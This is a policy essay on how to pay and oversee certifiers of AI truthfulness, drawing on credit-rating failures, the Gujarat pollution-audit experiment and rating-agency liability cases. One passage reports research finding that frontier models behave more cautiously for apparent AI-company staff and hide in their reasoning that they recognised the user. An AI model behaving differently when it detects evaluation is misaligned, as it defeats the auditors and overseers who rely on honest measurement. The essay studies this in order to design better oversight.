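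Some parts of truthfulness are easy to score objectively. SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI published in 2024, has 4,326 short questions, each with a single settled answer such as a name or a date. A marker records each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which takes little more discretion than recording whether a borrower has paid. But some of the test's own answers were wrong and it covered some topics too heavily, so Google DeepMind researchers later published a revised set of 1,000 questions. OpenAI and Google both sell the kind of model that these tests grade.

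A certifier would have much more room to favour a client when deciding how to score "I don't know". TruthfulQA, a 2021 test of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, counts a reply as truthful if it avoids stating a falsehood. A model that answers every question with "I have no comment" would get full marks for truthfulness, so the test also measures whether answers are informative.

Suppose three models each take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers them all and gets 30 wrong. Model B declines 40 and gets 5 of the other 60 wrong. Model C declines every question.

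| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 70% | 55% | 0% |
| Replies that contain no falsehood | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| Correct answers, out of those attempted | 70% | 92% | None attempted |
| Correct answers minus wrong ones | 40 | 50 | 0 |

Model A wins if the certifier counts correct answers, Model B wins if it also deducts a point for each wrong answer, and the useless Model C wins if it ranks models only by how few falsehoods they produce. If the certifier deducts k points for each wrong answer, Model A scores 70 − 30k and Model B scores 55 − 5k, so they tie when k = 0.6. There are respectable arguments for values above and below 0.6. A certifier that set k after seeing the results could therefore favour a big customer without anyone having to lie.

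The choice of questions can also determine whether a model passes. Suppose a model is right 95 per cent of the time on geography and 75 per cent on medicine, and the pass mark is 90 per cent. It would fail with 85 per cent on a test divided equally between the two subjects, but pass with 91 per cent if four-fifths of the questions were on geography.

On disputed questions, someone has to judge which answers count as correct. Evans and colleagues would accept a suitably hedged answer, but someone still has to decide what hedging is suitable. A certifier might also recheck doubtful markings only when a valued customer had narrowly failed, which would raise scores, just as selective rechecking could raise CDO ratings.

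Honesty tests avoid some of these disputes. MASK, published in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses neutral questions to elicit what a model believes, then gives it a reason to say something else. The marker compares the two answers. The certifier still has to decide how much pressure is fair and whether a false statement made while playing a role counts as a lie. A model with false beliefs can also pass, as long as its statements match them.

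Truthfulness is therefore complex enough that a developer could gain by shopping among certifiers, even if all of them are honest. The exception is narrow factual tests, on which competent certifiers should mostly agree.

### How quickly would a bad certificate come to light?

Suppose a model is certified as giving false answers to 2 per cent of questions, but the true figure is 4 per cent. An outsider who asks it 1,000 similar questions should find about 40 false answers instead of 20, a gap too large to be plausibly due to chance. At a hypothetical five cents per question, including marking, the test would cost $50. Nobody could have checked a AAA bond rating this way, because AAA issuers defaulted too rarely.

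Competing developers also have the skill and the motive to expose a generous grade. Cohere's researchers, for example, published *The Leaderboard Illusion* within weeks of Meta's private tests. Rival banks had less reason to attack one another's AAA ratings because they used the same agencies to sell similar securities.

Outsiders would still have trouble checking the certifier's results. They can repeat a test exactly only if the certifier publishes the questions, and then developers can train on them. If the certifier keeps the questions secret, it can dismiss an outsider's bad result by saying the questions were different. Publishing old questions after each round would help, but by the time outsiders used them, the model might have been trained on them.

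Developers also update their models often. A mortgage security keeps the same loans for life, but a developer can change a model a week after it passes and answer any criticism by saying that the fault has been fixed. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed that the model on Arena's leaderboard matched the one the public could use. An AI certifier might need to check each model several times a year, and TRUSTe missed many of its checks when it had promised only one a year.

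Another obstacle is that an AI model may behave better when it is being evaluated, which the mortgages behind a bond can't do. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. According to Krywko, the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's apparent identity. Models gave employees of AI companies more cautious answers, with longer and more critical reasoning. The effects were small on average, but the behaviour has become harder to detect because newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the user, as older ones sometimes did.

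Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, concludes that auditors need to sample models' behavior when the models don't detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that checking random conversations won't reveal new problems before they happen. Both seem right, because a certifier of truthfulness would need ordinary conversations to learn how often a model misleads people and deliberate tests to find rare but serious falsehoods. It would need both no matter who paid, but a certifier that wanted to please the developer would have an easy excuse for relying on the tests.

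The most serious problem is that a certifier may keep its customers even after its errors are exposed. Edelman's findings were public by 2006, and TRUSTe was still selling seals eight years later. Website visitors did not pay TRUSTe, so they could not punish it by leaving. The sites would have stopped paying only once the seal no longer impressed visitors, and Edelman points out that a certifier can survive as long as enough people are naive or slow to learn. The earlier comparison of the agency's fee with the risk to its reputation should therefore use the chance that the certifier loses business, which can be much lower than the chance that somebody finds the error.

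### Does any rule reward a certificate?

Of the conditions that led credit ratings to fail, the regulatory licence is the one least present in the certification of AI truthfulness today. American law gives a model no advantage merely because an outside body has certified it as truthful.

Federal purchasing rules, set out in memo M-26-04 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, require agencies to ensure that the AI models they use are ideologically neutral, truth-seeking and accurate. Forum AI's *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework* warns that agencies may rely on vendors' evaluations of their own models. If agencies accept those evaluations, a vendor gains little from buying an outside certificate.

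That could change quickly. A government agency with nobody able to test a model for neutrality or truth-seeking would find it convenient to treat a certificate as proof, as the SEC did with credit ratings in 1975. The certificate would then be worth money to developers even if it was inaccurate. Certifying neutrality also poses a problem that rating bonds never did, because each administration has its own idea of what neutrality means. A certifier might have to please the government as well as the developer, which is the political capture that Evans and colleagues feared.

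Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five AI verification organisations in a pilot scheme. According to AI Frontiers, their certificates would help companies in court without shielding them completely. Proposals of this type mainly concern safety, but a state could also ask verifiers to check truthfulness. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

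Insurers might give certificates value without any rule. One argument for the FRONTIER Act is that insurers can't currently price catastrophic AI risks because they have no trusted outside assessment (Fortune, 2026). An insurer that charged less for a certified model would lose money if the certificate was wrong, so it would have more reason to care about accuracy than a life insurer that bought AAA securities to reduce its capital requirement.

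### The case against the comparison

Sceptics can point out that corporate credit ratings held up reasonably well even though issuers paid for them. A truthfulness certificate might be more like a corporate rating, since it would cover a well-known product that millions of people use and competitors examine closely. If so, the failure of CDO ratings is the wrong precedent, and the conflict might raise grades by a small amount that users could learn to allow for.

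Supporters of private verification add that government would remain in charge. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes a model in which government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses competing organisations to check them. AI companies would take part voluntarily to gain a trusted signal and legal clarity. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed a similar idea, called "regulatory markets". Its supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the laboratories do and that fixed rules soon go out of date, while private verifiers are closer to the technology and have to compete.

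The argument about expertise is persuasive, but the argument about competition is weaker. Verifiers would compete for developers, as rating agencies competed for issuers and TRUSTe competed for websites, and the stricter of the two web seals stopped taking applicants. Licensing would help if the government checked verifiers' results and withdrew licences from those that were too generous. Checking would be easier for AI than for bonds, because the government could rerun a sample of the tests itself.

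An optional certificate with no official role would probably be worth too little to corrupt anyone, because users can see many of a chatbot's mistakes for themselves and a developer won't pay much for a badge that users ignore. But a small fee would also pay for less testing. TRUSTe's seals cost each site a few thousand dollars a year, and its small staff appeared to have little ability to detect breaches.

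The sceptics' case is strongest for questions with settled answers. If a certifier inflated a model's score on dates or capital cities, someone would soon prove it. The certifier would have much more freedom in judging whether a model hedges fairly on a disputed question or misleads a customer with half-truths during a sale, because outsiders would find those judgements hardest to challenge. Falsehoods told to win a sale or a campaign were among the main reasons Evans and colleagues wanted a truthfulness standard.

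## Which ways of paying certifiers reduce the conflict?

Who chooses the certifier probably matters more than who pays. Even an investor can want a generous rating, as an insurer does when it buys one to lower its own capital requirement. The best evidence that another arrangement can work comes from factories in Gujarat, India, where economists changed how pollution auditors were chosen, what they were paid and who checked their work. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on credit ratings or AI certificates.

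### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's more polluting factories have had to send the state's Pollution Control Board a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The written rules barred an audit firm from keeping the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the board to strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

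*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors probably made up their measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 stayed under the old rules while 233 followed new ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.

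Engineering colleges then made unannounced back-checks on a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

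Near the end, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93 per cent of factories met the legal limit for airborne particles, most of them narrowly. The back-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as legal. The new system cut that share by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

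About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less than those in the old, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator mostly saved closure warnings and power cuts for extreme violations, so an honest report seems to have changed a factory's behaviour only when the factory expected somebody to act on it. A few very dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the average difference, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

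The Pollution Control Board adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the benefits might shrink over time, for example if the people double-checking the audits began colluding with the auditors.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show how much each part of the new system contributed, because every factory in it got the whole package. Pay for accuracy is a partial exception because it started a year after the other parts. The pollution that auditors reported then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation in the new system and hardly changed in the old one. That suggests the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors in the new system had already reported more pollution in the first year, so the other parts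 had some effect without the bonus.

The evidence that back-checks mattered on their own is weaker. Near the end of the study, auditors who had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at factories under the old rules, presumably because they realised they could be back-checked there too.

Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another, and the earlier comparison for rating agencies helps explain why. An agency gains by inflating a rating when the extra fee, F, is more than p × d × V, the expected loss from being caught by investors. Random assignment reduces F, because a factory can't reward a lenient auditor with next year's work. Back-checks raise p, the chance of discovery. A fee that leaves a profit raises V, the value of keeping the job.

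Each part would be weak without the others. Auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings if there were no back-checks. A reputation for leniency would still attract customers without random assignment, even with back-checks. An auditor assigned at random but paid 24,000 rupees would still lose money by doing the work properly.

Under the old rules, auditors had to give up a factory after three years and could lose their licence for cheating, yet they falsified more than a quarter of their readings. Mandatory rotation, a common proposal for auditors and rating agencies, may therefore achieve little if the client picks the replacement.

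Gujarat was in some ways an easy case. Pollution auditors and back-checkers could use the same equipment and procedures, whereas certifiers of truthfulness may disagree about what counts as a false answer. The researchers also had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more offers of work than they needed. They had raised the money for the central fund for the study, so the experiment did not test whether a government could make factories pay into one.

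### A public board that assigns the rater

In May 2010 the US Senate passed a similar plan for structured securities, sponsored by Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican. The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) describes how it would have worked. An issuer seeking a first rating would have had to apply to a new Credit Rating Agency Board instead of approaching an agency itself. The board would have picked a qualified agency by lottery, rotation or some other method. It could have given more work to agencies that performed well, but could not have considered which agency the issuer preferred.

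An agency could refuse a job if it explained why in writing. Agencies would set their own fees unless the board decided that fee rules were necessary. Investor representatives would hold a majority of the board's seats, and issuers, rating agencies and independent members would each have at least one.

The plan did not become law in that form. Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the idea for two years and then set up an assignment system, as it judged "necessary or appropriate in the public interest". The SEC had to use the Senate's version unless it found a better one. Bush reads this as a clear instruction that the SEC ignored, but the qualifying phrase gave the SEC considerable discretion not to act.

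The SEC's staff finished the study on 18 December 2012, about five months late. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff compared an assignment system with other ways of paying for ratings and with changes to Rule 17g-5, which lets rival agencies see a deal's data. They recommended holding a roundtable. The SEC never adopted an assignment system.

The staff had several doubts about the plan. Issuers could still shop for ratings, because the plan let them buy more once they had the assigned one. Some agencies might not apply to take part. Even if most did, the market might not change much, because the three largest agencies then had about 94 per cent of outstanding ratings of structured securities, and a board that matched assignments to capacity would have sent most of the work to the same firms.

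Issuers could still shop for additional ratings, but an assigned rating could help anyway. Suppose the board's agency rates a tranche BBB, and the bank then pays two other agencies that rate it AAA. The bank can advertise the AAA ratings, but it can no longer hide the BBB rating, which came from an agency it did not choose. A cautious buyer could rely on the assigned rating and ignore the rest. S&P's ratings also seem to have improved when an investor-paid competitor covered the same companies, so one assigned rating might improve the others.

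A more serious difficulty is rewarding good work. An agency that gets its share of jobs by lottery has little reason to spend money on accuracy. The board could give more jobs to the most accurate agencies, but with bonds it might have to wait years for enough defaults to identify them. A board overseeing AI certification could recheck a grade within weeks.

Congress also asked whether the system would create moral hazard. If a public board picked the agency, investors might treat its rating as government-approved and do less checking of their own.

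Bush still favours the plan. She suggests that the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings could run it, with a selection committee of analysts, investors, issuers, auditors and bankers, and that issuers' fees could cover the cost. Critics fear that such a body would favour the big three. Bush thinks this unlikely because the body would be a non-profit, but that is too optimistic. A non-profit board can still prefer an established agency such as Moody's because it is unlikely to be blamed for that choice.

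*Credit Rating Agencies* (2012), a report by Congress's investigative arm, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists seven alternative ways to pay the agencies, none of which had come into use. Some of their designers said there was little incentive to develop them further. The agencies and banks stood to lose from a change, while the gains would have gone to investors in general, who had less reason to campaign for it.

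### Payment by users and large buyers

*Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2016) models a rating agency whose accuracy depends on effort that nobody else can observe. A flat fee gives the agency no reason to work hard, so its pay has to depend on how the rated company later performs.

"Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?" presents a model in which ratings contain more errors when the company orders them than when investors do. Both arrangements produce more errors than would be best for society. But investors order too many ratings, so having users pay also has a drawback. The model supports having users pay when accuracy matters most, and gives less support to having them pay in every case.

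In the model, an agency whose pay rewards both a correct first rating and correct revisions can become slow to admit its mistakes. A certifier with a bonus at stake might similarly delay withdrawing a bad certificate. This is a good reason to have someone else do the rechecking, as Gujarat did.

Users could pay for AI testing by subscription. A tester wouldn't need the developer's permission to test a released model, because anyone can open an account. Consumer Reports similarly buys the products it tests from ordinary shops. But a pass or a score is easy to copy, so people could get the results without subscribing. If the tester put its results behind a paywall, the people most likely to believe a false answer would probably be the least likely to see the results.

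Large buyers have more reason to pay for testing. A hospital group choosing a chatbot for a million patients could commission its own test, with questions about the medicines it uses. Such a test is most trustworthy before the group commits to buying, when its interests are close to those of its patients. Once it has signed a five-year contract and advertised the chatbot, it may prefer not to learn that the answers are poor.

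GlobalCapital's opinion piece *Dealers should pay for credit ratings* proposes that the banks that arrange and trade bonds should jointly own and fund a rating agency. Banks know how to exploit rating methods, so they would know how to fix them. The article concedes that banks would want top ratings for their own deals, but predicts that they would keep one another honest. The mortgage boom casts doubt on this, because the banks all gained from easy AAA ratings. The nearest equivalents to these banks in AI would be cloud companies and app stores, and several of the largest also build models or own shares in companies that do.

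GlobalCapital also fairly points out, in defence of issuer payment, that everyone knows issuers want high ratings, while investors may want higher or lower ones depending on what they own. A known bias is easier to allow for, provided that it is about the same size for every issuer. Efing and Hau's evidence suggests that the bias was larger for the agencies' large customers.

### A compulsory levy

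A smaller reform is to charge the fee before the work starts. The big rating agencies agreed to do this in a 2008 deal with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo. A bank could then no longer avoid paying for a rating it disliked, but it could still hire a different agency the next time.

A levy would go further by requiring every developer above a certain size to pay a fixed charge into a common fund, which would pay the certifiers. A developer that got a bad grade would owe the same amount the next year. America's accounting regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, was set up with similar funding from a compulsory fee on listed companies. But it uses the money to supervise auditors, and companies still hire and pay for their own audits.

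A levy doesn't settle who chooses the certifier. If each developer could spend its share of the money raised at any approved certifier, the certifiers would compete for developers' business as before.

A flat charge is hard on small developers. A charge based on sales is fairer, but a few companies would then supply most of the money. Those companies couldn't withdraw it over a bad result, but they could lobby the legislature to cut the rate. Certifiers who knew this might avoid upsetting all of them at once. Fixing the rate for several years would help.

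### A public certifier

A government could employ the testers itself. It would need no fee from developers and could require access by law. The closest example in this history is the valuation office of America's state insurance regulators, which rated private loans more strictly than the agencies did. That comparison is disputed, but one would expect lower ratings from an office that doesn't need the issuer's business.

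Public inspectors have their own failings. Gujarat's High Court brought in private auditors because it thought the state's inspections had failed to enforce the pollution rules. A government also has to compete with AI companies for staff, and may want its own country's companies to succeed.

A government certifier might also bias its judgements for diplomatic reasons. GlobalCapital gives the example of the Chinese agency Dagong, which rated Russia one notch above the United States. Dagong may have sincerely believed that rating, but investors had an obvious reason to doubt it. People abroad would be just as suspicious of a government that certified its own country's chatbots as truthful.

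A public body might do better rechecking private certifiers' work than serving as the main certifier. It would need fewer staff, since it would only repeat a sample of the tests, and a dishonest grade would require both the private firm and the public body to go along with it.

### Donations and endowments

Donors already pay for some of the best independent testing of AI models, so the testers don't need to please a paying developer. But donors can stop giving, or give too little to test every model several times a year.

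An endowment would make the income steadier. In 2012 two foundations linked to the German media company Bertelsmann proposed a non-profit agency to rate countries' debts. It would have needed to earn roughly 4 to 6 per cent a year on about $400 million of capital to cover annual costs of $15 million to $25 million. The foundations published trial ratings of countries including Germany, Japan and Brazil, and asked governments, companies and individuals to contribute. By 2015 they had not found enough support, and they gave up. An endowed agency can publish an unwelcome rating without losing income, but only if donors hand over the money before they know what the ratings will be.

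Non-profit status alone offers little protection. TRUSTe was a non-profit until 2008, but its income came from the websites it certified, and by then its privacy seals were already a bad sign about a site.

### One scheme for certifying AI truthfulness

Several of these ideas can be combined. The following scheme is hypothetical, and so are its figures.

Suppose a law makes the developers of the 20 most widely used models pay 0.03 per cent of their AI sales into a common fund. If those sales come to $100 billion a year, the fund receives $30 million. Each model gets a test every three months, which makes 80 tests a year. At a flat fee of $250,000 per test, that costs $20 million and leaves $10 million for writing questions, back-checks and administration.

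A board accredits five certifiers and, before each test, draws one by lot from those with no financial tie to the developer. Each certifier does about 16 tests a year and may not sell anything else to developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors earn endorsements in particular specialities and work as consortia. A small team with medical expertise could then handle the medical questions without running the whole test.

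A separate panel writes the questions. Before each round it publishes the scoring rule, including how many points a model loses for a wrong answer, so that no certifier can pick a rule to suit a particular developer. Every model in a round gets the same 2,000 questions. Certifiers see them only when the round begins and send them through ordinary paid accounts, which makes the test harder for the developer or the model to recognise. The panel publishes the questions afterwards and never reuses them. Certifiers also search for rare, serious falsehoods and report those results separately.

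University laboratories then rerun half of the tests without warning, using a new set of 2,000 questions. If somebody leaked the original questions to a developer, that developer's model will probably do worse on the new ones. Each round needs two sets, so the panel has to write 16,000 questions a year.

The laboratories would back-check half the tests, rather than the fifth checked in Gujarat, because there are far fewer tests to learn from. Suppose a model's true rate of false answers is 4 per cent. Two honest tests of 2,000 questions each will usually come within 1.2 percentage points of one another, so a certifier that reported 2 per cent would probably stand out. A certifier that took half a point off every model's error rate would not stand out in any single comparison, but after eight back-checks, a year's worth for one certifier, its results would be too low by half a point on average.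 Chance alone would produce an average gap that large less than one time in forty. If the laboratories checked only a fifth of the tests, the board would need about two and a half years to gather similar evidence.

The board can base a certifier's fee for all its tests on its back-check results, as in Gujarat, and can withdraw its accreditation if it seriously inflates grades. In the earlier example, the certifier's business was worth $20 million and the discount factor was 0.9. If inflating a grade gives the certifier a 50 per cent chance of losing that business, its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.9 × $20 million, or $9 million. A developer would have to secretly offer more than $9 million to make cheating worthwhile.

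Finally, the board publishes every result and allows each developer one attempt a round, so a developer can't keep taking the test in secret until its model passes by luck. Brundage and colleagues would let developers correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. They would also have findings lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold, so a certificate would expire if the developer changed the model substantially.

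| Part of the scheme | Conflict it reduces | Conflict that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Levy and common fund | Developers can't withhold a fee after a bad grade. | They can lobby for a smaller levy. |
| Random assignment | Certifiers can't win work by being lenient. | Developers can still offer bribes or future jobs. |
| Flat fee above cost | Certifiers don't have to skip tests to undercut rivals. | A lazy certifier can keep the fee and do little. |
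| Hidden questions, fixed scoring | Developers can't prepare for the test, and certifiers can't adjust the rule afterwards. | The question writers may leak or favour certain views. |
| Back-checks | Lazy and generous certifiers risk discovery. | The laboratories may be lenient too, or share a mistaken answer key. |
| Publishing every result | Developers can't hide failures. | Users may ignore the results. |

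### Too few certifiers

The threat to remove a bad certifier works only if the board can manage without that certifier. If one of the five loses its accreditation, each of the others has to do 20 tests a year instead of 16. If two lose it, the remaining three have to do about 27 each. The board may then give a warning instead, and certifiers will expect it to.

Ties to developers make the shortage worse. If three of the five certifiers share an investor or a recent employee with a developer, the lottery for that developer can choose only between the other two. The developer will soon know both firms well, because each will test its model about once every six months on average. The board could relax its conflict-of-interest rules or accept less competition, but neither option is attractive.

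Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to spend time learning a client's business. That might suit an audit of a developer's internal safety controls. A truthfulness test of a public model needs much less inside knowledge, so the board can choose an auditor by lot every time. Brundage and colleagues list increasing the number of auditors without lowering quality as one of the field's most urgent problems. A flat fee that reliably covers the work would give new firms a reason to enter, but the board would have to avoid accrediting weak firms just to fill the list.

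### Who controls the board and the questions?

If a board holds its lottery in public, it has little room for favouritism in the draw. The board has more discretion over which certifiers it accredits and which ties disqualify them, so a developer seeking influence would focus on those decisions.

Filling the board with users would not fully remove the conflict. The Senate's plan gave investors a majority, but many investors before 2008 had wanted AAA labels on high-yielding securities. Similarly, a company that has built its products on one developer's model relies on the certificate, but a bad grade would embarrass it almost as much as it would embarrass the developer. Seats for researchers and consumer groups would dilute that interest in good grades, and the board could bar members from voting on models that their employers use.

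Political pressure is harder to prevent. The law that protects the fund from developers also lets the legislature cut the levy or replace the board. Politicians dispute some well-established answers. Childhood vaccines do not cause autism, for example, but a minister who believed they did might press the panel to drop the subject. That would attract less attention than marking a true answer wrong, but publishing old questions would at least let outsiders notice when a topic disappeared.

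The panel could limit the official grade to questions on which the evidence is clear. For disputed subjects, it could publish the model's answers with marks from several groups of judges who disagree with one another, but no overall score. That would give a government less to influence, but the certificate would tell users little about how a model handles the subjects on which others most want to sway them. Donors could fund a separate test of political claims that no minister could cancel, although developers who did badly would ask what the donors believed.

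## Would legal liability keep certifiers honest?

A certifier that had to pay for harm caused by its bad certificates would have a reason to be accurate, even if developers chose and paid it. Rating agencies faced little of this pressure before 2008, because American investors who sued them usually lost. Later cases went better for investors, mainly where an agency had rated a product for a small group of buyers. A certificate of AI truthfulness would mostly reach the general public, whose claims are the hardest to win.

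### Why investors seldom won

Rating agencies told courts that a rating is an opinion about the future, and *Liability of credit rating agencies* (De Bruyne, 2016) quotes their description of ratings as the "world's shortest editorials". The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which guarantees free speech, protected them in two ways. First, courts will not punish an opinion that nobody can prove false. In 2007 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by the software company Compuware, ruling that Moody's ratings of it were predictions. Second, when a statement concerns a matter of public interest, the person suing must generally prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. An agency that had carelessly used a bad model was not liable under that test.

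Investors also had no contract with the agency, since the issuer had hired it. To recover money they lost through the agency's carelessness, they therefore had to show that it owed them a duty of care. Some states recognize that duty only if the relationship is almost as close as a contract. In California, the agency must have meant to influence a limited group of people in a particular kind of transaction.

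The third protection was the SEC's Rule 436(g), which exempted NRSROs from liability under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. A company that sells securities to the public must file a registration statement. If the statement contains a serious falsehood, Section 11 lets buyers sue the accountants and other experts who agreed to be named in it. Buyers do not have to prove that the expert meant to deceive them, but the expert can escape liability by showing that it investigated properly and had reasonable grounds for what it said. The exemption made rating agencies immune from these suits, even though an accountant could be sued over a careless audit in the same document.

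Banks that sold mortgage securities had no such exemption. Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022) cites an estimate that financial institutions had paid $250 billion over these securities since 2009, while the agencies had largely escaped investors' lawsuits. The signatories wanted the agencies to face more liability, but their comparison is fair.

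### Ratings written for a few buyers

The free-speech defence was weaker when an agency had not addressed the public. *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley* concerned Cheyne, a structured investment vehicle, which borrowed for short periods, bought longer-term securities that paid more interest, and kept the difference. Cheyne collapsed in 2007, and its investors accused Moody's and S&P of fraud, along with Morgan Stanley, which had marketed Cheyne's notes.

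In September 2009 Judge Shira Scheindlin let the fraud claims continue. According to Reuters' *Ruling* (2009), she held that the ratings did not count as speech on a matter of public concern, because the sellers had offered the notes privately to a few chosen investors. PLANADVISER's *Judge Rejects Free Speech Shield for Credit Raters* adds that the agencies' fees were more than three times the normal rate and depended on their giving the desired ratings.

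The next month the judge dismissed the investors' contract claims because they could not show that a contract existed, according to Gass, Kim and Twiss in *The Changing Landscape For Credit Rating Agencies*. Davis Polk, the law firm that defended Morgan Stanley, reports that in June 2010 the judge refused to let the investors sue on behalf of everyone who had bought the notes. After nearly five years of work by their lawyers, Robbins Geller, fourteen investors settled in April 2013, two weeks before the trial, so no jury decided whether the ratings were fraudulent.

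In *California Public Employees' Retirement System v. Moody's Investors Service, Inc* (2014), the California Court of Appeal went further, because the pension fund (CalPERS) accused the agencies only of carelessness. CalPERS had bought $1.3 billion of top-rated notes from Cheyne and two other SIVs and lost hundreds of millions of dollars, possibly more than $1 billion. The agencies had recognised that an SIV might become unable to borrow, but they assumed it could then repay investors by selling its securities. A crisis that stopped an SIV from borrowing would probably also drive away buyers for those securities.

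The court found enough evidence for the case to continue. The agencies had helped to design the SIVs, and their ratings described the SIVs' present condition as well as predicting the future. The agencies also knew that only certain large investors could legally buy the notes, so the group they might have to compensate was limited. Moody's had told users on its website not to rely on its ratings in any investment decision, but the court held that such disclaimers would not defeat a claim unless the investor's reliance was "preposterous and irrational".

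CalPERS did not know about the purchases when its outside managers made them. It could still show reliance, because its rules barred those managers from buying notes without the required ratings.

The court was ruling on whether to throw out the case early, and it did not decide the First Amendment question. S&P settled with CalPERS for $125 million in 2015, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

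Australian courts reached a final decision in a similar dispute. In 2006 and 2007, local councils in New South Wales bought complicated notes that the bank ABN Amro had created and S&P had rated AAA. Greenacre and O'Connor report in *Federal Court Awards Damages in Decision Against Credit Rating Agency* that the notes fell to less than 10 per cent of their purchase price. The councils won at trial in 2012, and three appeal judges unanimously upheld the decision in 2014, according to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014).

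The judges in the Bathurst case, named after one of the councils, based their decision on how S&P had reached its rating. S&P had used ABN Amro's model instead of building its own, and had accepted the bank's figure of 15 per cent for volatility, a measure of how much prices move. De Bruyne recounts that S&P could easily have calculated the figure itself and would have got about 28 per cent. The judges held S&P liable because no reasonable agency would have rated the notes that way, so they did not have to decide which rating the notes deserved.

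The judges also found that the councils were vulnerable because they could not assess the notes themselves. CMS's *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors* points out that expert investors, or buyers of simpler products, would find it much harder to win on this basis.

### What S&P and Moody's paid the government

The largest payments came from lawsuits and investigations by governments. In February 2015, S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion, half to the federal government as a penalty and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement with S&P* lists the facts that S&P acknowledged. S&P executives had admitted that the company decided when to test and introduce updates to its CDO model partly based on how the updates would affect its relations with issuers. In 2007,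 S&P also kept issuing and confirming good ratings on mortgage securities without adjusting them for the downgrades it expected.

S&P neither admitted nor denied the government's allegations, according to Orrick's *DOJ and State AGs Announce Settlement with Credit Rating Agency* (2015). In practice, it accepted certain facts but did not accept that it had broken the law.

Moody's settled in January 2017 for nearly $864 million, with $437.5 million going to the federal government and $426.3 million to 21 states and the District of Columbia. The Department of Justice said Moody's acknowledged using a more lenient standard than the one it had published. Griffin and Tang measured this kind of departure in CDO ratings. According to JD Supra, Moody's stressed that the agreement contained no "admission of liability".

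S&P's payment was more than five times what it had earned in 2006 from rating mortgage securities and mortgage-related CDOs. But it came at least eight years after the ratings, and such a long delay weakens the deterrent.

In the earlier example, an agency could earn $1 million by inflating a rating, with a 4 per cent chance of losing a business worth $20 million. Its expected loss was $0.72 million, so it inflated the rating. Suppose it might also have to pay $50 million in damages eight years later. With a discount factor of 0.9, those damages are worth about $21.5 million today (0.9⁸ × $50 million). The agency would now refuse to inflate the rating if it thought the chance of paying was above about 1.3 per cent. If it had to pay after one year, a chance of just over 0.6 per cent would be enough.

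A small chance of a large payment can therefore deter inflation. It can also frighten an honest agency.

### The repeal of Rule 436(g)

Congress used the Dodd-Frank Act to try to end the agencies' exemption. Section 939G cancelled Rule 436(g), effective 22 July 2010. An issuer that put a rating in its registration statement then needed the agency's consent to be named as an expert, and giving that consent would expose the agency to liability under Section 11.

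S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS withdrew permission to publish their ratings in public offering documents, which held up a $1.08 billion sale of securities backed by Ford car loans, according to American Banker's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*. Regulation AB, an SEC rule, required the documents to disclose any rating on which the sale depended, so issuers could not comply without the agencies' consent.

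The SEC's staff relented the same day. In *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market*, Cross (2010) announced that issuers could omit ratings for six months. In November the staff extended this relief "pending further notice" in a letter to Ford's finance company, *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (SEC, 2010). The letter said that without an extension, issuers could not register these securities for public sale.

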